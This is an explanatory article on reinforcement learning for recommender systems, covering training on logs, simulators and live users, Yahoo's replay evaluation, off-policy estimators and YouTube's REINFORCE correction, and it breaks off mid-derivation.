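# Reinforcement learning in recommender systems: training on logs, in simulators or on live users

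## Recommendation as a learning problem, and what learning on live users costs

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large collection to show a particular person. The items might be videos on a home page, songs in a queue, posts in a feed or advertisements beside an article. Most recommenders learn from records of behaviour. They use what a person and similar people did before to predict what that person will click, watch or buy, and they show the items that rank highest in those predictions.

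Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A recommender trained this way could plan for a whole evening or year of use, whereas an ordinary predictor considers only the next click. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, trace the idea back about two decades and credit deep neural networks, which can handle very many users and items, with making it practical. A chess program can lose a million games to itself without harming anyone, but a recommender learns by showing items to real people, and its mistakes can bore or annoy them, or worse.

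### From a catalogue to a screen

Platforms have too many items to evaluate each one closely at every visit, so they usually choose recommendations in stages. A Google course for developers describes this design, using YouTube as the example. A fast, rough first stage, called candidate generation, cuts billions of videos down to the hundreds or thousands that might suit the user. The ranking stage then uses a slower, more precise model to score these and choose about ten to display. A final stage removes anything the user has explicitly disliked, moves fresher videos up and keeps the selection varied.

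*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a YouTube system with one deep model for each of the two main stages, retrieval and ranking. This split is still common. The published code for the For You feed on the social network X, xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), also runs retrieval before ranking.

Some newer systems try to replace the stages with one generative model, which generates codes for items much as a language model generates words. Results so far are mixed. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model at the streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking steps, and raised the number of active users by 1.41%. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports weaker results for OneRec, which pioneered the approach. When OneRec's own top picks were shown directly to users, time in the app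 rose by 0.01%, in effect no improvement over the old cascade. It rose by 0.54% when OneRec only proposed 512 candidates per request and a second model chose among them.

The stages matter because they limit what a system can learn. A candidate generator selects from the whole catalogue and passes a few hundred videos to the ranking model, which can never learn about a video that the generator leaves out.

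A user may scroll past a recommended item, click on it, watch it for twenty seconds or twenty minutes, press "like", or close the app. The platform logs each reaction along with what it showed and to whom, and trains the next version of the recommender on these logs.

### One evening as a decision problem

Suppose a woman opens a video site at eight in the evening. The site has her viewing history, the hour and the type of device. It shows her a video, she watches some of it, and the site then chooses another with slightly more information than before. This process repeats until she leaves.

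Researchers model such a sequence as a Markov decision process. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$, and each symbol has a counterpart in the evening:

- The state $s_t$ is everything about the situation that matters before choice number $t$: her history, what she has already seen tonight, the time.
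- The action $a_t$ is the video that the site shows.
- The transition $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next situation, including the one in which she has gone to bed.
- The reward $r$ is the number that training tries to make large, here the minutes she watches.
- The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much a minute at the next step counts against a minute now.

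The policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the system chooses what to show, given what it knows of her. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which videos a policy should show. Suppose a viewer watches a sensational clip for 4 minutes and then stays for another video half the time, while she watches a slower video for 3 minutes and stays nine times in ten. If $r$ is the minutes watched per video and $q$ is the probability that she stays, a policy that always shows the same kind is worth $V = r + \gamma q V$, which gives $V = r/(1 - \gamma q)$. At a discount of 0.9, the clips are worth $4/0.55$, or about 7.3, and the slower videos $3/0.19$, or about 15.8. At a discount of 0, only the current video counts, so the clips are worth 4 and the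 slower videos 3. The slower videos become the better choice once the discount exceeds roughly 0.48. A myopic policy, trained only for immediate reward, would show clips, and the viewer would leave after an average of two videos instead of ten.

A state is "Markov" if it contains everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next. This is an idealisation when applied to people, because the site cannot observe a user's mood or whether she is looking at the screen. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues class recommendation as a partially observable problem for this reason. A common workaround is to give the model a longer history, in the hope that it can infer some of the missing information.

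A simpler model, the contextual bandit, leaves out transitions and treats each choice as a one-step problem. The system sees the context, picks an item, collects the reward and assumes that the pick has no effect on later situations. That assumption greatly reduces the data needed, and it may do little harm where visits are short and separate. But if recommendations do change the user's state, a bandit algorithm treats those changes as if they happened on their own and misses the best policy, as Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*. In the evening above, a bandit that maximises minutes per video ends up recommending the clips.

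### Exploration, and where the experience comes from

The probabilities in that example were given. A real system has to estimate them, and it can learn how she responds to slow videos only by showing some to her or to people like her. Exploration means showing items that the system does not currently rate best, in order to learn about them. A crude version gives one slot in a hundred to a random item, while subtler ones favour items whose estimates are most uncertain. Without any exploration, a video with a wrongly low estimate is never shown, so the system collects no data to correct it.

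In live learning, the system recommends items using its current policy and updates that policy from users' reactions. If it overestimates the value of slow documentaries, it shows too many of them, users leave, and it lowers the estimate.

Off-policy learning uses data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, which is usually the one that ran the site before. Offline reinforcement learning is the strict case, in which the system trains on a fixed dataset with no new interaction. Either way, the log contains a viewer's reaction to the video she saw but not to the thousands she didn't see. If the new policy overrates a documentary that the old one never showed, the log has no data to correct the estimate.

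A user simulator, a program that stands in for users and reacts to recommendations, guesses the missing responses. The policy can try any recommendation on it any number of times, but what it learns is only as accurate as the simulator. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built on AI agents, lists the situations in which developers use simulators: new users or items without a history, privacy rules, and too little traffic for experiments. Some reinforcement learning methods also need the results of several actions from the same state. No live site can provide these because, as *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) points out, showing one item already changes the user's state. A simulator can hold one user's history fixed and try twenty different videos on it.

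Training on logs and learning on live users can overlap. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes a loop in which the old controller's logs train a first policy, that policy runs the system and produces new data, the new data train a second policy, and so on. Each round trains on stored data, but over many rounds the system learns from the consequences of its own choices. If a round lasts ten minutes instead of a month, most people would call it live learning.

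### Training on users and testing on them

Nearly every large platform also experiments on its users through A/B tests, which are different from training on live users. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the platform compares the two groups. The new policy is finished before the test begins. Users' reactions determine whether the platform adopts it, but do not change it during the test. A live result therefore does not show whether the policy was trained on live users. *RecoMind* (2025), for example, trained a policy in a simulated environment and then deployed it on a video streaming platform, where engagement rose in line with the offline results.

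Live training tries every intermediate policy on some users, including policies that still perform badly, whereas an A/B test tries only one or a few candidate policies on a share of users, normally after offline checks. The platform can also stop an A/B test when its metrics drop.

Platforms have good reason to test a policy on live users even when its offline results look excellent. Among 39 papers on reinforcement learning for sequential recommendation, Deffayet and colleagues found 24 with an offline evaluation, and 22 of those measured only whether the model ranked highly the item the user chose next. A policy can score well on that measure by copying the old policy. The predicted reward also tends to exceed the real one, because a policy shows the item with the highest estimated value, and an item is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's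 curse. A log cannot reveal the error if the old policy never showed that item.

### The case against learning live

The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems, and the 2020 paper reordered and tested them. They are limited samples; delays; very large sets of states and actions; constraints that the system should rarely or never break; partial observability and change over time; multiple or badly specified goals; the need to respond quickly; training from fixed logs; and operators who want explanations. Some of these, especially the choice of reward, affect a recommender however it learns. Training from logs is itself on the list, which weakens the case for using logs to avoid the other obstacles. But several of the nine count directly against learning on live users.

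Reinforcement learning usually needs many trials. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave each algorithm 30,000 episodes on tasks such as making a simulated figure walk. If an episode is an evening of videos, one viewer would need 82 years to supply that many, but 30,000 viewers could supply them in one night. Perhaps that is why the 2020 paper does not list limited samples among the difficulties for recommenders in particular. A big platform has plenty of data overall, but much less about any given item, and still less about how a given kind of person responds to it.

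Take the simplest thing a platform might want to know, the rate at which people click on one item, and suppose the true rate is 2%. After $n$ random showings the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To get within half a percentage point takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

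showings, which establish only that the rate lies somewhere around 1.5% to 2.5%. For a million items the bill is 3 billion showings. A platform that sets aside 50,000 random showings a day would need about 60,000 days, or 165 years, to cover its catalogue once. That buys a single average per item, before any personalisation. With 100 groups of users whose tastes differ, the figure becomes 16,500 years. Sequences, the reason for using reinforcement learning in the first place, have not entered the sum yet: ten videos in a row from a million allow $10^{60}$ different evenings.

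In practice, an engineer would use a model that shares what it learns between similar videos, which needs far fewer showings of each, or a bandit algorithm, which soon stops showing poor items. An item with a true click rate of 2% goes 300 showings without a click only about once in 430 times, so 300 showings without a click are reason enough to drop it. Heavy traffic also makes testing faster. YouTube says its short videos, Shorts, average over 200 billion views a day. Using one in a thousand of those views, it could test a million items in about 15 days.

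But YouTube's catalogue is far larger than a million videos and keeps growing, with over 20 million uploads on an average day, by the company's count. Showing each new video 3,000 times would take 60 billion showings a day, close to a third of the Shorts figure, though the comparison is loose because uploads include longer videos. Most of those showings would also go to videos that few people now watch. According to research by the analyst firm Omdia, reported in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026), the least-watched 99% of videos account for just 9% of total viewing time. Some of them may be better than that suggests, since people have few ways to find a video that no system recommends.

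**Bad recommendations while the policy learns.** A real system has no separate practice ground, so the policy has to behave acceptably from the first day. The 2020 paper measures the cost as regret, the reward lost before the policy reaches its final level. If that takes $K$ episodes, the best final policy earns $R^*$ per episode and the learner earned $R_i$ in episode $i$, the normalised regret is

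$$\frac{1}{R^*}\left[K R^* - \sum_{i} R_i\right]$$

If a learner needs 1,000 evenings to settle and meanwhile earns 60% of the reward it could, its regret is 400, the same loss as if 400 evenings had produced no reward. In a simulator that number describes the algorithm's efficiency, but on a live site real users also receive the worse recommendations while it learns.

In measurements from working platforms, modest exploration has reduced engagement less than one might fear. *PIE* (2023) reports an experiment on a large video recommender in which one group of users received exploratory videos but the system made no use of their reactions, so they got none of the benefit of exploration. Their engagement fell by 0.53%. This exploration was limited and fairly well chosen; uniformly random videos would presumably reduce engagement more, and YouTube's engineers ruled out random exploration for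 their own recommender. The average also doesn't show whether engagement fell slightly for everyone or sharply for a few users, which matters if, as the 2019 paper insists, a recommender has to work for every user.

Some researchers dispute that exploration harms users in the long run. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes exploration that serves the system, which researchers believe worsens the user's experience in the short term, from exploration that helps a person discover new interests. It cites evidence from live systems that the second kind improves satisfaction over time, but criticizes earlier work of this kind for ignoring safety.

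Safety risks are harder to quantify. A platform may have rules about what it must never suggest to certain users. Some algorithms break such rules during training and follow them afterwards, which is acceptable only if the training happens in a simulator. Logs are of limited help because they contain few violations. Training on live users also raises the questions of whether they have consented and how the law applies if they have not.

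A click arrives within seconds, but it takes longer to learn whether the user was satisfied or comes back next month. The 2019 paper cites work on recommenders whose true reward may take weeks to arrive, and in online advertising the horizon can run to months. A system that must wait four weeks for the result of each policy before improving it can do so only 13 times a year. One option is to reward a quicker signal, at the risk of rewarding the wrong thing.

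In the 2020 experiments, the two algorithms coped much better with late rewards than with late observations or late actions. On the easier tasks, performance dropped markedly only when the reward came 100 steps late. It dropped sooner on the humanoid figure, where it is harder to tell which action deserved the credit. These results may understate the problem for a live platform, because simulated steps take very little time, while a platform has to wait for its users to respond in real time.

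The part of a recommender that answers requests has only milliseconds to respond, and learning usually happens elsewhere. To update a policy immediately, a platform has to match each recommendation it shows with the user's reaction, compute the change, check the result for errors and send it to every machine that serves users. Pipelines designed for periodic retraining do none of this continuously. *RecoMind* describes even the move from ordinary supervised learning to reinforcement learning as costly, risky and resource-intensive, and says that deployments on web-scale recommenders remain scarce.

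Live learning also depends on the people who own the system. The 2019 paper notes that they usually demand some minimum performance before a new policy is deployed. They can examine a finished policy because it stays fixed. A policy that changes every few minutes can pass their checks on Monday and perform badly on Tuesday, so they would have to trust the learning procedure and whatever alarms monitor it. This objection is mostly about money and organisation, and a firm that wants live learning badly enough can build the systems and processes it requires.

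**Catalogues and tastes change.** The 165 years in the example are absurd partly because few of the items would still matter at the end. A news story is stale in a day. Tastes shift with the season, fashion and age, and possibly in response to the recommender itself. In the 2020 experiments, changing a task's physics after training (the length of a pole, the friction of a joint) often made a policy fail completely, and wider variation during training slowed learning.

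Changing tastes are a weaker argument against live learning than they seem. They shorten the useful life of what a live learner finds out, but they do the same to logs and simulators, which start out of date and do not register later changes. If users tire of a singer they liked last week, a live system will at least record the skips.

### Whether platforms must avoid it

Deffayet and colleagues conclude, as many papers assume, that online exploration is often impossible, so the policy "must" learn from a fixed dataset. The 2019 paper starts from much the same difficulties but argues that, because good simulators are rare, the policy has to learn from the real system's data and do all its exploring there, carefully. The 2020 paper takes a position between the two. It accepts that some online experimentation with recommenders is possible and calls for using the huge stores of logs.

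The difficulties above don't rule out learning on live users in general, and how serious they are depends on the system. A page with 40 news stories needs 120,000 random showings to learn 40 click rates to the accuracy in the example. At 50,000 showings a day, that takes less than three days, and the clicks come back within minutes. A video site that wants to know what keeps people satisfied for a year has to wait much longer for feedback. Whether a platform "must" avoid live learning is therefore an empirical question to be tested case by case, and some platforms already train on their live users.

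## Yahoo's news page: judging a new policy from randomised logs

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page was the Today Module, which listed four news articles and featured one of them with a large picture and a summary. Human editors refreshed a pool of about 20 articles every hour. Yahoo's researchers wanted an algorithm to choose the featured article for each visitor. They treated this as a contextual bandit problem with one choice per visit, and scored a click as 1 and anything else as 0.

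To compare such algorithms without running each one live, the researchers set aside a slice of the traffic as a "random bucket". On every visit in this bucket, the site featured an article picked from the pool with equal probability, and logged the article, some facts about the visitor and whether she clicked. The site picked visits for the bucket afresh each time, so a visitor who refreshed the page might get the normal service again. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used about 4.7 million of these logged visits from 1 May 2009 to tune their algorithms, and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare them.

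The random draw matters because, in an ordinary log, an article's click rate depends partly on which readers the old policy showed it to. If that policy showed a story about iPods mostly to teenagers, the log contains plenty of data on how teenagers respond to it but very little on how pensioners do.

### Replay, step by step

The method for testing an algorithm on this log, known as replay, is short:

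1. Take the next logged visit. Give the algorithm the visitor's features and the articles then in the pool, but not the article that the site showed.
2. Let the algorithm pick an article.
3. If it picks the article that the site showed, keep the event. Count the click, if there was one, and let the algorithm learn from it.
4. If it picks any other article, throw the event away and leave the algorithm as it was.
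5. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of events kept.

With $K$ articles in the pool, the random draw matches the algorithm's pick with probability $1/K$, regardless of the visitor or the article picked. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of visits, and their clicks are real clicks on articles the algorithm picked. Li and colleagues prove that any history of kept events is exactly as likely under replay as in a live run, provided that visits are independent draws from an unchanging population. The proof also covers algorithms that change after every click.

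With 20 equally likely articles, replay discards about 95% of the log, so a million logged events leave about 50,000 matches. If a policy's true click rate is 4%, those matches still give a 95% interval of about 0.17 percentage points either side, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from a policy with a 4.5% rate. The error grows with the square root of the number of articles, $K$, so doubling the pool requires a log twice as long for the same accuracy.

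For algorithms that learn, a single replay can be inaccurate even if the average over many replays is accurate. For example, an algorithm might choose between two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does, by flipping a coin at the first visit and showing the same article from then on. Its expected click rate is one half, but every replay returns either 0 or 1, however long the log. Results vary less for sensible algorithms. In 100 runs on random halves of a log of over 4 million visits, the standard deviation was about 2.4% of the mean for the least stable of three algorithms and below 1.5% for the other two.

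### The click results

The simplest competitor in the 2010 comparison was $\epsilon$-greedy, which features the article with the best record so far, except on a fixed fraction of visits, when it features a random one. The UCB algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") explores more selectively, by adding a bonus to articles whose click rates are still uncertain. Neither takes any account of who the visitor is. The new algorithm, LinUCB, does. The researchers boiled down over 1,000 raw facts about each visitor (age, sex, region, past reading on Yahoo's sites) to six numbers, five for her similarity to five groups of readers and one constant. For a visitor with features $x$, LinUCB features the article $a$ with the highest value of

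$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted click rate. The second is the uncertainty in that prediction, weighted by $\alpha$. It is large when few similar visitors have seen the article, because the matrix $A_a$ accumulates the features of every visitor who has seen it.

Yahoo kept its actual click rates secret, so the figures below are multiples of the click rate from choosing articles at random. They cover only the visits on which the algorithm showed the article it currently rated highest, and it explored on a separate share of the traffic.

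| Algorithm | Learning from all events | Learning from 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| LinUCB, separate model for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some features shared between articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

With all the data, the best version of LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than $\epsilon$-greedy. A policy given each article's popularity in hindsight, but no information about visitors, reached only 1.615, so most of the gain must have come from matching articles to people. When the algorithms learned from only 1% of the events, the LinUCB version that shares what it learns between articles did best, with 20.1% more clicks than $\epsilon$-greedy. Each result is a replay estimate from a single run.

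Visitors in the random bucket clicked about 44% less often than they would have under the best version of LinUCB. Replay still needed live exploration, but confined it to one group of visits. Yahoo could then test any number of algorithms on the same 36 million events, including algorithms invented after the visits took place, without showing visitors a bad algorithm's choices. A live test needs new visitors for each algorithm. The lost clicks were tolerable partly because editors had vetted every article in the pool. Showing someone a random video from all of YouTube would be much worse than showing them a random pick from 20 good news stories.

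### Checking replay against live traffic

In a follow-up, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues tested whether the offline estimates were right. Over ten days in November 2009 they collected about 40 million events from a random bucket. In a second bucket, the site showed everyone the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating the estimates every five minutes. The researchers recorded which article the second bucket showed at each moment, replayed those choices on the random log, and compared the result with the clicks in that bucket. The two were very close for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole policy on each of the ten days.

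This agreement required one correction. Returning visitors in the live bucket often saw the same article again and were presumably less likely to click each time, while those in the random bucket usually saw a new one. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single visit. A bandit model leaves out this kind of effect, where seeing an article once changes how a person reacts to seeing it again.

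The comparison was rougher for algorithms that learn. The live site followed business rules that the logs didn't record (an editor might force an article into the featured spot for an hour), so offline and live click rates differed by a factor that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues instead tested whether that factor was the same for different algorithms on the same day. Over 16 days, they compared a model that showed everyone the most popular article with one that showed each of 18 age and sex groups the most popular article in that group. The slope of one factor against the other was 1.019, close to the 1 expected if the factors were the same. Over 18 days in 2010, the same comparison for a model that made a separate prediction for each visitor gave a slope of 1.113.

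They conclude that replay preserves the relative performance of algorithms even when such rules apply. The second figure is a reason for more caution. A regression slope is only a rough guide, but if read as a ratio, it implies that replay misjudged one model relative to the other by about 11%, an error nearly as large as LinUCB's 12.5% lead over $\epsilon$-greedy.

### When some items were likelier than others

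Few platforms can afford to show everything with equal probability. Most logs come from a behaviour policy that strongly favoured some items, and replay as described above would give the wrong answer on them. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this with importance weights. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, give the general form. If the behaviour policy $\pi_0$ produced $n$ events, each with a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is

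$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Suppose a site has 1,000 visits from teenagers and 1,000 from pensioners, and someone proposes showing everybody article B. The old policy showed B to half the teenagers and a tenth of the pensioners. The log has 500 teenage showings with 40 clicks (8%) and 100 pensioner showings with 2 clicks (2%). Since the two groups are the same size, the new policy would have a click rate of 5%. The raw click rate on B is 42 out of 600, or 7%, which is too high because teenagers are overrepresented in those showings. With the weights, each teenage click counts twice and each pensioner click ten times, which gives $(40 \times 2 + 2 \times 10)/2{,}000$, or 5%.

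On Yahoo's uniform logs, every match has a weight of 20 and every mismatch a weight of 0, so replay differs from inverse propensity scoring only in dividing by the actual number of matches instead of the expected number. Dividing by the actual total of the weights is a common refinement known as self-normalisation. It usually makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows. Engineers can also use importance weights to train a policy, as YouTube has done.

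The formula works only if the old policy gave some probability to every item that the new one might show, a requirement called the support condition. Suppose the old policy never showed B to pensioners. The log then contains no pensioner clicks on B to weight up, so the estimate falls to $80/2{,}000$, or 4%, as if no pensioner would ever click. The self-normalised version gives 8%, as if pensioners clicked at the same rate as teenagers. More data from the same policy would not correct either estimate. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, state a strong version of the condition, in which the old policy must give every action a positive probability in every context.

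A tiny probability satisfies the condition but makes the estimate very noisy. If the old policy showed an item once in a thousand visits, each click on it gets a weight of 1,000. With a million events and a true click rate of 4%, the 95% interval is then about ±1.2 percentage points, compared with less than ±0.2 when the probability is one in twenty. The platform must also know the probabilities. If the log records the pensioners' chance of seeing B as a fifth when it was a tenth, the estimate falls to 4.5%. Unrecorded business rules like Yahoo's cause this sort of error.

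### Predicting the missing clicks

The direct method trains a model on the log to predict the reward of any item for any visitor, then averages the predictions for the items that the new policy would show. It needs no probabilities, and its estimates vary much less from one log to another because no single click gets a large weight. But the model learns mainly from the items that the old policy showed most often, and it may be badly wrong about those that the new policy would show most often. In the example, a model that ignores age would learn a 7% click rate for B from the log and predict 7% for the new policy. The model also predicts rewards for items that the old policy never showed, but these predictions may be little better than guesses.

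A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

$\hat r(x_i, a_i)$ is the predicted reward for the item that the site showed, and $\hat r(x_i, \pi)$ is the predicted reward for what the new policy would show. The faulty 7% model predicted 35 clicks from the teenagers, who clicked 40 times, a surplus of 5 with weight 2. It predicted 7 clicks from the pensioners, who clicked twice, a shortfall of 5 with weight 10. The correction is $(10 - 50)/2{,}000$, or minus 2 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 7% to the true 5%.

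Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) show in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the probabilities, so it is zero if either error is zero. When both the model and the probabilities are wrong, the estimator can do worse than inverse propensity scoring. For example, with the faulty model and the faulty record of the pensioners' probability, the doubly robust estimate is 6.25%, while inverse propensity scoring gives 4.5%.

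To measure such errors, they took nine public datasets in which every example has a known correct label and hid all the outcomes except that of one randomly chosen label, as if only that label had been shown. On 20,000 examples of letters of the alphabet, the typical error in estimating a classifier's failure rate was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for inverse propensity scoring and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. The direct method had a smaller error than inverse propensity scoring on the two smallest datasets, with 336 and 214 examples, where noise mattered more than bias. They also estimated the average number of visits by 3.85 million users of a web portal from deliberately unrepresentative samples. The doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of inverse propensity scoring.

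Dudík and colleagues write that the doubly robust method "virtually always improves" on inverse propensity scoring. That seems a little strong, since it did very slightly worse on one of their nine datasets, and all these tests used exactly known probabilities. Gupta and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee lower variance and that plain weighting sometimes does better in practice. An extended version of the paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), applies the idea to policies that learn as they go. It makes better use of the log than replay does, but introduces a small bias that the user can control.

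### Several choices in a row

So far each visit has involved one choice. To judge a policy over a sequence, the weight has to cover all the choices in it, so the separate weights multiply:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the policy makes three choices in a row, again from 20 equally likely articles, a random log matches all three with probability $1/20^3$, or one in 8,000. A million logged sequences would then contain about 125 matches. If 4% of visitors click on the third article, the estimate rests on about five clicks. With ten choices, the chance of a full match is about one in ten trillion.

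The growth is slower if the new policy stays close to the old one. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted records are worth about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. That average is 20 per choice in the Yahoo example, which gives the earlier figures of 50,000 and 125. If the average is only 1.1 per choice, a million sequences of ten choices are still worth about 385,000, but a million sequences of fifty choices are worth only about 8,500. Logs are therefore good for judging small policy changes over short sequences, but not the large changes over long sequences for which reinforcement learning is most interesting.

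Deffayet and colleagues list this exponential growth in variance as one weakness of importance weighting, but they object much more strongly to the usual test of predicting the user's next choice. They cite experiments in which greedy recommenders did at least as well on this test as ones trained for long-run reward. Switching the test to a slower reward, such as how long a customer stays satisfied with a product, would capture the lasting effect of one recommendation but still miss the effects of a series, such as boredom when the recommendations are too similar.

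Replay on Yahoo's random log avoids part of this criticism. A new policy scores no higher for copying the old one, and its score comes from real clicks on the articles it would put first. But replay measures clicks one visit at a time, so it too would miss the harm if a policy won clicks today but drove readers away by the end of the month.

The choice of test can change which model does better, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) illustrates. Models trained to predict user choices were slightly better at retrieving the items that users went on to choose, but a reinforcement learning model did better on every off-policy estimate of reward over a session. The second result calls for caution because the reinforcement learning model was also trained with off-policy corrections. Deffayet and colleagues warn that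 errors in training and evaluation are then likely to coincide. In the extreme case, a policy trained and evaluated with the same weights looks optimal however bad it is.

### Catalogues of millions

Yahoo also had unusually few articles to choose from, only 20. With a million equally likely items, a million random showings would match the new policy's choice only once on average. Takehi and colleagues report that weighted methods work well with large samples and fairly few actions, but that high variance can make them fail otherwise.

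Large platforms choose items in stages, which complicates the support condition. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, points out that a new candidate generator changes both the value of the policy and how well that value can be estimated from the old log. He proves that choosing a generator by its retrieval score alone, ignoring what the ranker will do with the candidates, can give an arbitrarily bad result. He instead takes the doubly robust estimate for the two stages together and subtracts a penalty based on the average squared weight, which lowers a policy's score if it relies on pairs of generator and item that are rare in the log. He tested this method only in simulations and on a reconstruction from a public set of film ratings. Gupta and Liao (2025), in *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, also estimate the joint value of both stages, and they train the two together.

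These remedies still need at least estimates of the old probabilities, which are often unavailable in a multi-stage advertising system. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, therefore returned to the direct method for advertising at Meta. They give more weight in training to logged events that resemble what the candidate policies would show, so that the model is most accurate on those events. The weighted model chose between policies better than an unweighted one, both in a simulator and on production traffic. They also derive a rule for deciding whether to trust the offline choice or send the candidates to an A/B test, based on the share of a candidate's traffic that would go to items with too little history in the log.

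## YouTube's video recommender: learning from logs made by older policies

YouTube used importance weights to train one of its candidate generators. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) describe the method and a series of tests on live users in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Rawat (2026) considers it the clearest published example of reinforcement learning theory applied in an advanced commercial recommender, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

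### Why YouTube learned from logs

Chen and colleagues thought simulation wouldn't work for YouTube because a recommender's dynamics are too complex for a simulator to produce realistic data. They also ruled out crude exploration such as $\epsilon$-greedy, because random picks from a catalogue of millions would most likely include inappropriate videos.

The learner could not control the live system in real time either. Records of users' reactions arrived in batches every few hours, and the learner updated its parameters many times between deployments. By the time it used a record, the policy in training was no longer the one that had made the recommendation. Much of the log also came from YouTube's other recommenders, which followed very different rules.

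In robotics, engineers often handle this mismatch by keeping each new policy close to the last one until fresh data arrive. Chen and colleagues rejected that approach because YouTube's catalogue and its users' behaviour change so fast that the policy has to change substantially too. They also rejected Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action and picks the highest, because it can be unstable with neural networks and often needs a lot of tuning. Rawat adds that Q-learning would have to take a maximum over millions of videos, most of which have few records. He also notes that YouTube published no experiment comparing the two approaches.

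### The policy gradient

The policy has two parts. A recurrent neural network reads the user's history one event at a time, along with details such as the page and the device, and condenses it into a list of numbers $s$. Every video $a$ has its own list of numbers $v_a$. The closer the match between the two, the higher the video's probability:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s^\top v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s^\top v_{a'} / T)}$$

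The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Training adjusts $\theta$, all the numbers in the network and in the video lists.

To find out which way to adjust them, write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a whole sequence $\tau$ of recommendations and reactions, and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

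$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The logarithm turns the probability of the sequence into a sum, with one term for each choice by the policy and one for each change in the user's state. The user's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. This is why the method needs no model of how people behave. A choice also can't affect rewards that came before it, so each choice needs credit only for the discounted reward from that point on, $R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$. The result is an algorithm called REINFORCE:

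$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Suppose the policy shows a video that it had a 0.2 probability of choosing, and the viewer watches for 10 minutes. If each video has one adjustable score, the update raises the shown video's score in proportion to $10 \times (1 - 0.2) = 8$. It lowers every other video's score in proportion to 10 times its own probability.

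Rewards are never negative here, so training raises a video's score each time it earns a reward, and a dull video that appears often can get more increases than a good one that appears rarely. When the policy learns from its own choices, the effects balance on average, because raising one video's score also lowers the others'. In a log, the older policies decided how often each video appeared, so the increases and decreases no longer balance.

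### Correcting for the older policies

Importance weights restore the balance. If $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy and $d$ is how often a policy brings users into a given state, the full weight for the choice at step $t$ is

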